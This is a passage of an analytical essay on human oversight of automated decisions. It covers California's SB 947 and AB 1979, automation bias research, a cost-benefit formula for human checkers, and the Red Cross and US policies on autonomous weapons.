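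The employee learns about the system only when the employer announces the decision. The employer must then give her a separate written notice that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output. The notice must also include a human contact and explain her right to a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data. She gets no hearing before the decision and has no right to appeal it.

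The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the rules. The penalty is $500 per violation, and a court can also grant injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees. Once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This provision is valuable because the employer has all the records. However, it refers to "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions, whereas the duties concern disciplinary and termination decisions, so an employer may well argue that the provision does not cover an ordinary dismissal.

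A more serious weakness is that the employer itself decides whether it relied on the scores enough to require notice. If the van company decides that it did not rely primarily on them, it sends no notice, and the driver may never find out that the cameras played a part in her dismissal. In that case, the shift in the burden of proof won't help her, because she won't know she has grounds for a challenge.

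### How the law changed on the way

Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill by the same senator, Jerry McNerney, in October 2025. That bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), would have required employers to tell workers about an automated system at least 30 days before first using it for decisions about pay, schedules, promotion and much else. Employers would also have had to keep a list of their systems and tell job applicants about any used in hiring. The bill would have covered independent contractors, who include many delivery drivers, and banned the use of customer ratings as the main data for decisions about workers.

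HR Dive, a trade news site, quotes Newsom's objection that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". According to Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, he also thought it overlapped with new rules from the state's privacy agency. Those rules are better drafted than either bill on human involvement. They count a decision as involving a human only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. SB 947 leaves these rules in force for the businesses they cover.

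SB 947 dropped the advance notice, the list of systems, the limit on customer ratings and the coverage of contractors. It also reduced the driver's right to a copy of twelve months of her data to a right to a description of it. In other respects the new law is stronger. SB 7 required the reviewer to look at the output and compile other relevant information, but it did not bar an employer from using an output the reviewer had found to be wrong, and it did not shift the burden of proof.

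Legislators weakened SB 947 before passing it. An early draft, according to a California Legislature analysis, required review whenever a system assisted a decision, and required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation. By June, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, "primarily" had replaced "assist", but the independent investigation remained. Legislators removed that requirement before Newsom signed the bill. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that they also removed a worker's right to sue. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, nevertheless describes the bill as requiring verification when employers use these systems "to assist" in dismissals, which is broader than the text legislators passed.

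The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which co-sponsored the bill, nevertheless called the new laws the strongest of their kind in the country and said that they would ensure human control. In the same statement, Liz Shuler, who leads the national federation, said there was a long way to go before workers had a say in how employers develop and introduce AI. SB 947 does not give workers that control over adoption. SB 7's advance notice would have been a small step towards it, since workers cannot bargain over a system they have not heard of. SB 947 does let a union waive the law in a collective agreement that provides its own protection from management by algorithm.

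A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947. Employers can reasonably complain about its breadth. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a guide to the bill by the employers' law firm CDF Labor Law, notes that the bill covers more than tools sold as AI and applies to employers of every size. A shop that ranks its cashiers by till errors could fall under it. The burden is still modest, because the shop has to do something extra only when it disciplines or dismisses a cashier based mainly on the ranking. The firm advises employers to use trained reviewers and document each review, which is more than the bill requires.

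### Clinical decisions

Newsom signed AB 1979, which concerns AI in health care, on the same day. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) requires hospitals and clinics to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when software informs a patient's care. They may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. A hospital could break this rule by using an infusion pump that changes doses by itself, if changing the dose legally requires a licence.

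SB 947 sets out a procedure for a single event, including a reviewer's duty to corroborate. AB 1979 has no equivalent duty because it protects a general ability and prescribes no procedure. It is stronger on competence, since everyone it relies on holds a professional licence, and its ban on independent performance applies regardless of how heavily anyone relies on the machine.

The bill's April draft was firmer. It required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a system's output, and that a professional exercised independent judgement when approving a decision based on that output, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The final wording requires only that the professional retain the ability to exercise that judgement. A nurse who accepts every pump setting without reading it still has this ability but isn't using it. The hospitals'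 lobby opposed the bill in May, arguing in *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (Farouk, 2026) that AI tools merely assist clinicians. It became neutral after the amendments, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* (2026).

A companion bill, AB 2575, would have banned retaliation against clinicians who used that ability. Its author, Assemblymember Liz Ortega, told Capitol Weekly (*AB 2575*) that health workers were in a "double bind", because they could follow the machine and be blamed or override it and risk retaliation. David Simon of the hospital association objected that the bill would shield a clinician whose override harmed a patient. His concern was fair, but legislators had partly addressed it. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) explains that the amended text banned only retaliation based solely on an override or on reliance, and left intact the clinician's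 duty to meet the standard of care.

Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on the day he signed the other two bills. Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that he did so because the Labor Commissioner would have had to decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. That objection supports giving the job to someone else, perhaps the licensing boards, rather than leaving clinicians unprotected. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, counted seven union victories out of nine bills, but quoted the state labor federation's president as saying that unions still had to "demand human oversight" in health care.

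### Quasi-automation and the moral crumple zone

Ben Wagner, a researcher on technology and human rights, coined the term "quasi-automation" in 2019 for systems that are fully automatic except for a person who rubber-stamps the result. His examples included border searches based on airline passenger records and the moderation of social media posts. He argued that the law encourages such arrangements because it usually regulates either a person's decision or a machine's. Rules that apply only to decisions made "solely" by automated means, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, create this incentive, and the word "primarily" in SB 947 reduces it but does not remove it.

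Quasi-automation also changes who takes the blame. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this effect a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame in a similar way, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases was Three Mile Island, where much of the early blame fell on operators whose control panel had misled them.

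The death of Elaine Herzberg is a more recent example. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed her as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber paid to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for switching off the car's original emergency braking while Uber's software drove. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had failed at her job, so some of the blame was deserved. But the job required her to stay alert for hours while doing almost nothing, which people have been known to do badly since at least the 1951 air traffic report.

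Laws on human oversight can enlarge the crumple zone by giving every error a named person to blame. California already prevents anyone who developed or used an AI from defending a lawsuit by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, according to CalMatters (2026). AB 2575 would also have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing that a health worker's failure to override the system cut off their own liability. National Nurses United (2026) described this provision as protection against being made a scapegoat. Newsom vetoed the bill, so hospitals in California can still try that argument. His veto message did not discuss the provision, so it is unclear whether he objected to it.

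### Drafting that makes control harder to fake

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which covers people who find work through apps, avoids several of these problems. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It requires a human to make any decision to end a worker's contract or close their account. This duty depends on the decision's effect on the worker, so a platform cannot avoid it by arguing that it relied on the software only a little. A human could still approve a decision without reviewing it, but overseers must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal and discipline for doing so.

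The table compares how far the laws meet the five requirements in their own text.

| Law | Evidence from outside the machine | Time | Competence | Authority to refuse | Protection for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No | Only "necessary support" | Yes | Yes | No |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
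| EU Platform Work Directive | Not specified | Only "sufficient human resources" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California's privacy rules | Any other relevant information | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| California's SB 947 | Optional | No | No | Yes, over use of the output | Not expressly |
| California's AB 1979 | No | No | Yes, through licensing | "Reasonable steps" to preserve judgement | No |

Giving reviewers enough time is the requirement that legislators most often leave out and the one that costs employers most. A law could require employers to record how many cases each reviewer handles and how long she spends on them, and to give those records to the regulator. The law should probably not set a target for how often reviewers disagree with the machine, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting outputs at random.

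A few changes would make SB 947 much better. Replacing "or" with "and" in the clause on corroboration would require some evidence from outside the system. The obvious source is the employee, who could give her account before the decision. Requiring employers to give the notice to every employee dismissed partly because of an automated score would stop them from deciding who finds out. Legislators could also borrow the privacy agency's definition of a competent reviewer and the directive's protection for reviewers who refuse.

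All of this costs money. Capitol Weekly reports that the Labor Commissioner's office expected to spend $3 million to $7 million a year on AB 2575, and the public health department another $1.8 million to $3.6 million. Sarah Rahman, a doctor who oversees clinical software at an Oakland hospital, agreed with the bill's aim but worried that it treated low-risk and high-risk tools alike and would create more paperwork than hospitals could manage. A legislature can afford to require independent evidence, trained reviewers and enough time only for a short list of functions. The van company, for example, could need a full review before a dismissal but none before the software suggests a refresher course.

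## Measuring whether the person makes the function safer

Even a trained reviewer with enough time and full authority can do more harm than good, because she will sometimes overrule the machine when it is right. Whether she makes a function safer depends on how often the machine is wrong, how many of its errors she catches, how many correct outputs she overrides, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

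### When a checker helps

Suppose software sets the dose for each infusion in a hospital, and a nurse checks every dose before the pump starts. Let e be the share of doses the software gets wrong, c the share of those errors the nurse catches, and w the share of correct doses she wrongly overrides. Let L1 be the loss from a missed error, L2 the loss from a wrong override, and k the loss from each check in wages and delay.

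Without the nurse, the expected loss per dose is e·L1. With her, the errors she misses still cost e·(1 − c)·L1, her wrong overrides add (1 − e)·w·L2, and the check itself adds k. She helps if the loss with her is smaller than the loss without her, which simplifies to:

e·c·L1 > (1 − e)·w·L2 + k

The left side is the harm she prevents, and the right side is the harm and expense she adds.

Suppose a nurse reviews 10,000 doses set by software, catching 40% of errors and overriding 1% of correct doses, and k is zero. If the software gets 2% of doses wrong, it makes 200 errors and she catches 80. She also overrides 98 of the 9,800 correct doses, so her review is worthwhile only if a missed error is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a wrong override. If the software improves and gets only 0.5% wrong, she catches 20 errors and overrides 99.5 correct doses on average, so a missed error has to be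 about five times as bad.

| Software's error rate | Errors in 10,000 doses | Errors caught | Wrong overrides | Cost of a missed error, relative to a wrong override, above which she helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 80 | 98 | 1.2 times |
| 0.5% | 50 | 20 | 99.5 | 5 times |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 99.9 | 25 times |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.4 | 100 | 250 times |

As the software improves, the nurse has fewer errors to catch but almost as many correct doses she might wrongly override. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the required ratio. A nurse who made dosing safer when the hospital bought the software can therefore later make it less safe, even if she is as good at her job as before.

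Whether the person makes the function safer depends much on what an override does. If the nurse replaces a correct dose with a wrong one, her mistake may do as much harm as the software's, and even at a 2% error rate patients would be safer without her. If her override only pauses the infusion while a pharmacist looks at it, the result may be a ten-minute delay. Hospitals can sometimes make a checker worthwhile just by changing what an override does.

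Rare errors can still justify a checker if they are catastrophic. Suppose one in 10,000 of the software's doses would kill the patient, and each check by a nurse costs $5. Checking 10,000 doses costs $50,000 and prevents 0.4 deaths on average, or $125,000 per death prevented. It also causes delay from about 250 needless pauses. American transport regulators value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so the nurse's checks are well worth their cost.

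This assumes that the nurse catches 40% of the errors that kill. She might catch most misplaced decimal points but almost never notice that the software has used another patient's kidney tests. If the second kind of error causes most of the deaths, her average catch rate will make her look more useful than she is. A hospital should therefore estimate c and L1 separately for each serious kind of error.

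The formula includes only the harm from errors and the cost of checking, so it cannot be used to decide whether to keep a person for reasons that would still apply if the machine made no errors.

### Why people miss rare errors

The table keeps the nurse's catch rate at 40% as the software improves, which is probably too high. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted that designers install automatic controls because they work better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the controls are working. The operator loses skill through lack of practice, and even a motivated person cannot watch a display that rarely changes for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

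Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later research in 2010. They distinguished complacency, in which people check a machine too little, from automation bias, which leads people to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission) or to act on its wrong advice (an error of commission). They found that both affected experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias.

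Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task somewhat like baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found a similar effect with automated advice. People made more automation-bias errors when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

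So the software's error rate, e, and the nurse's catch rate, c, tend to fall together. If her catch rate drops to 20% by the time the software's error rate reaches 0.5%, she catches only ten of 50 errors, and a missed error has to do about ten times as much harm as a wrong override for her review to make the function safer.

### What reviewers do with wrong advice

Several experiments have measured how people respond when automated advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, covers a 2023 study in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested mammogram readings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

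These alarming figures show how much bad advice can mislead people in a laboratory, not how often it harms patients. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and harms of advice separately. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts did better overall with the AI, but wrong AI advice led them to abandon their own correct assessments at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. Other medical studies have found reversal rates of 6% to 11%.

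The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. An employer who lets reviewers approve with one click but requires a two-page form to refuse should therefore expect few refusals.

People also reject good advice, which the formula counts as a wrong override. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a simulated target, then offered them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. They compared the cadets with 702 similar members of the public in nine countries. Rejecting good advice was more common than following bad advice, and the cadets were better than the public at judging when to trust the algorithm.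 Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it.

Catching unfairness may be harder than catching factual errors. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. For a law that relies on such reviewers to stop discrimination to work, they would have to catch it more often than they did in this experiment.

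### Judges who overrule a risk score

Bail decisions provide evidence from real cases. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published a study of New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013, in which they trained software to predict which defendants would miss a court date if released. They could not directly compare its choices with the judges', because nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. But the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released far more people than others. So they started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, and used the software to select the riskiest for jail until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. They could then check how the remaining defendants had actually behaved.

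"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated that using software to decide which defendants to jail before trial could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. Results were similar for other outcomes, including new arrests. This is strong evidence that software predicts better than judges, but the study compared judges' decisions with the software's and did not measure what happens when a judge reviews the software's recommendation.

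In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured whether judges reduced misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by overriding an algorithm. Judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States saw the algorithm's recommendation to release or detain and could override it. The study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look inaccurate. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

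About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random. The other 10%, who beat the algorithm, overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for apparently similar defendants, but seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

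An average across human judges is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular judge should be allowed to override the score. Teaching judges which facts deserve weight would be easier to defend than reserving overrides for the best judges, because a court would struggle to explain to a defendant why her judge may not depart from the score when another judge may. The findings also strengthen the case for letting software release low-risk defendants, because that would stop a judge from jailing them because of a stranger's crime.

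### Whether people and AI do better together

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments dated from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

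The result depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. Where the AI outperformed people, adding them lowered its performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, so this is fairly direct evidence about human checkers.

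Two tasks from the same research team illustrate the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. Adding people to the AI therefore meant four more errors per 100 reviews. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI's help 90%, which meant 17 fewer errors per 100 pictures than with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well also know when to distrust the AI.

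The results behind these averages vary widely, and the tasks, which researchers chose, may not resemble real jobs. Showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference, which is discouraging for laws that rely on explanations to make oversight work. AI has also improved a lot since June 2023, so there are probably more tasks now in which people lower the machine's performance.

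A 2024 trial with 50 doctors supports the same conclusion. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with access to a language model scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. But written cases make a model look better than it would in practice, because someone has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to include.

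Some evidence favours human checking. In a randomised trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a model's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model usually spotted these, and working with it reduced errors overall. The trial did not test the model alone, so it did not measure how much the cardiologists improved on it.

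A person may also help more by giving an independent opinion than by reviewing the machine's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and AI made different errors, which tended to cancel out. The errors can't cancel out if the doctor has seen and adopted the AI's answer.

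### The Swedish mammography trial

A trial of breast cancer screening is the best example of a well-designed division of work. Each mammogram in Sweden is normally read by two radiologists. In the trial, an AI scored each one for risk, marked suspicious areas, and sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Radiologists still decided which women to call back.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to standard reading by two radiologists. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and which the earlier screening may have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. That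 12% difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that the new procedure was not worse by more than the 20% margin set in advance.

Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, with the same rate of false alarms. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research published from 2015 to 2025, the procedure also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

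The Swedish trial and the study of the 27 radiologists tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately supplied the wrong suggestions that misled the radiologists so badly, while the trial measured the overall effect of a working system, most of whose advice was presumably good. Besides giving advice, the AI in the trial sent the riskiest images to two readers. Cancer was less rare among those images, which may have made it easier to find.

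The trial shows that radiologists with AI did better than radiologists without it, but not that the radiologists improved on the AI, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone. In another Swedish study, according to the same review, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and AI alone found 2% fewer. This suggests that adding a radiologist to the AI finds about 6% more cancers. Whether that justifies the radiologist's time depends on how many healthy women she also called back.

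### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks legislators have relied on human checkers without asking for this kind of evidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. All of them were based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms well.

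Green argues that the evidence mostly contradicts this assumption. People are poor at telling good advice from bad, and they follow bad advice and reject good advice. In his experiments with Yiling Chen, members of the public predicted defendants' behaviour with and without a risk score. Those who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone.

He argues that oversight rules do harm even when they seem merely useless, because they make systems that governments should not be using appear legitimate. An agency that doubts an algorithm's accuracy or fairness can promise that an official will make the final decision, and use the algorithm anyway. In the 2016 Wisconsin ruling, for example, the court had concerns about risk scores but let judges consider them in sentencing, provided the scores came with written warnings. A judge who then fails to correct a bad score can become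 what Elish called a moral crumple zone.

Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight, in two stages. An agency would first have to show in writing that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this case and approve or reject it before the agency could use the algorithm. People could still oversee the algorithm in operation, but the main safeguard would become control over whether the agency adopts it.

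Defenders of oversight can argue that the evidence is less bleak than Green suggests. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers paid by the task, who had little reason to care whether their answers were right. All four studies without automation bias used experts on tasks from their own work. Three of the nine studies that found the bias also used such experts, but the effects were much weaker.

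Green acknowledges a case in which officials oversaw software well. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores reports of child neglect and abuse, and staff decide which ones to investigate. A technical fault caused it to display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even when overriding them required a supervisor's approval. Staff could also look at other records, a kind of independent evidence that many oversight laws don't require.

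*Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025) concludes that governments should design human involvement better and move beyond simple approval. Green could accept this and still ask to see the evidence before the agency starts. He has the better argument, because the Allegheny staff and the bail judges show that some overseers work well and others badly, and an agency cannot know which kind it has without checking. But his evidence does not support the stronger conclusion that people are generally incapable of oversight.

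A more practical objection is that Green's rule is expensive and slow to meet. The Swedish trial began in April 2021 and its final results appeared in January 2026, by which time hospitals could buy newer software. A county welfare office can't run a trial with 100,000 people, and requiring full evidence for every algorithm would delay the good ones too. Elected representatives may also approve a bad system as readily as an agency does. The rule makes most sense for high-stakes functions, and an agency could meet much of it with cheaper tests of its own reviewers.

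### How an agency can test its reviewers

The most direct test is to plant errors. Airport security services do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and recording whether the screener notices. A benefits agency could put known wrong recommendations among a reviewer's ordinary cases, count how many she catches, and intercept the rest before they affect anyone. The share she catches is an estimate of c. If she catches 40 of 100 planted errors, her true rate is probably between 30% and 50%. If she catches 8 of 20, the range is about 20% to 60%.

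Planted errors should resemble the ones the agency fears most, including errors that look plausible, and they should be rare. Software with a 0.5% error rate makes 50 errors in 10,000 cases, so planting 100 more would triple the number. Reviewers would encounter errors more often than usual, stay more alert, and appear better than they are. To estimate w, the agency can also include cases where an expert panel has confirmed that the machine was right, and count how many the reviewer overrides.

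Override rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret, because they combine overrides of wrong outputs with overrides of correct ones. The expected rate is e·c + (1 − e)·w, where e is the software's error rate, c is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer overrides, and w is the share of correct outputs the reviewer overrides. If the software is wrong in 2% of 10,000 cases, a perfect reviewer overrides 200 and corrects every error. A reviewer who overrides 200 cases at random has the same rate, but on average corrects four errors and spoils 196 correct outputs.

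The rate can still reveal a problem when the agency knows roughly how often the machine is wrong. An outside audit that the EDPS cites found that Spanish police agreed with VioGén, software that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. If VioGén were wrong in 5% of cases, officers might have been correcting every error, but if it were wrong in 20%, they could have corrected at most a quarter of its errors.

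Time per case is a similarly limited measure. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds was enough to show that doctors were not reading the files, but a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each case may just be slow. The agency learns more by comparing her times on easy and difficult cases and by checking whether she catches fewer planted errors late in a shift.

The EDPS suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the machine's output when a decision is not urgent. The agency can then count how often seeing the output led a reviewer to abandon a right answer or correct a wrong one, as the pathology study did. It can also check the outcomes of a sample of overrides, although in bail cases this works only for defendants who were released.

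Agencies should use the results to train reviewers before they use them to punish anyone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training on cases the machine is known to have got wrong. The EDPS also cites research in which experiencing a machine's failures during training reduced automation bias. This seems to work better than a warning. Agencies will have to repeat the tests, because habits change. Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that Kentucky judges adjusted to a new risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old practice.

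If reviewers do badly, the agency can give them fewer cases or better evidence, or have an override trigger a second opinion. If they still miss too many errors, the agency has to ask whether the software is safe enough to run alone. If it isn't, the agency should stop using the software for that function, because a reviewer who can't find the errors won't make it safe.

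## Keeping human control over the use of force

Weapons are a good test of whether people can demand human control of one function without opposing automation in general. In most disputes over automation, the same people want to protect both safety and jobs, so it is hard to tell which matters more to them. But hardly anyone who wants a person to choose targets is trying to keep soldiers employed, and armies see removing people from the battlefield as a benefit.

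### What the campaigners accept

The best-known advocates of human control are the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 organisations. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect a match for a "target profile", such as the shape, heat or speed of a type of military vehicle. It need not use AI, and even a landmine fits the definition. A weapon does not qualify merely because it navigates autonomously or locks on to a target that somebody has already chosen.

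Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently asked questions* likewise treats robots for bomb disposal, mine clearance, transport, and search and rescue separately from the weapons it wants to prohibit. The coalition worries that someone will arm these robots, but it does not ask states to give them up. It asks for prohibitions combined with regulation "rather than a full 'ban'", so even some weapons that select their own targets would remain lawful. It also recruits technology workers as allies and tells them that a treaty "would not stifle innovation".

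The Red Cross fears harm to civilians and combatants, escalation, and attacks that break the law. Stop Killer Robots also warns of an arms race and of "digital dehumanisation", by which it means reducing people to data points and then acting on the data. Better sensors would not resolve the concern about dehumanisation. Neither organisation's main reasons concern employment.

### The Red Cross proposal

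The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage, and to take precautions. A commander who fires at a particular building can judge whether that strike meets these rules. If she activates an autonomous weapon, she does not know what it will strike, or exactly when or where. The ICRC argues that she must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period in which it is active. She can do this only if there are few possible strikes.

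The Red Cross wants a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, which would probably include those that go on learning after launch. The treaty would also prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. A soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded becomes protected at once, and a civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. A target profile written before launch can't reflect these changes.

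The treaty would limit all other autonomous weapons in four ways:

- **Targets.** They could attack only certain types of object. The Red Cross favours objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars. A lorry is a civilian object until an army uses it.
- **Duration, scale and area.** They could operate only for a limited time, over a limited area and with a limited number of strikes.
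- **Situation.** Armies could use them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- **Supervision.** A person would have to supervise them effectively and be able to intervene and switch them off in time. Where necessary, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself.

These limits do not require anyone to approve each shot. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles could meet all four, as long as a sailor can stop it. For attacks on people, however, the proposal in effect requires a human decision.

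According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, the proposal fits current military practice. Most autonomous weapons now in use attack missiles, radars or warships, and nearly all have a supervisor who can intervene. Landmines are an exception. The proposal would restrict armies more in future, because they are investing in swarms and in loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target.

### The American formula

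The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is a revised version, intended partly to make failures rarer and less harmful. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the international talks, the US government explained that "appropriate" is flexible because no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon. The government added that judgement does not require manual control, since a commander can also exercise it by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon.

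Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Instead, it requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. If a weapon cannot finish its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, it must stop or request further instructions. These limits resemble the Red Cross's, but the department sets them itself for each weapon.

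The laws of war apply to all the examples in the table.

| Weapon | Red Cross proposal | Directive 3000.09 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised gun that protects a crewed warship from missiles | Allowed | Allowed, normally without senior review |
| Munition that circles a town for hours looking for lorries | Not allowed, because civilians are present and lorries are not military by nature | Possible after senior review |
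| Drone that searches for enemy fighters and shoots them | Prohibited | Possible after senior review |
| Swarm that goes on learning after launch | Probably prohibited as unpredictable | Possible after senior review, with new tests if learning changes how it operates |

The American formula can allow for a weapon that nobody foresaw, whereas a fixed list might forbid one that would spare civilians. But officials can lower the "appropriate" level without changing the directive's wording.

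The directive may already be changing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the latest update to January 2023. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline. In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Work to establish it was under way by December, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

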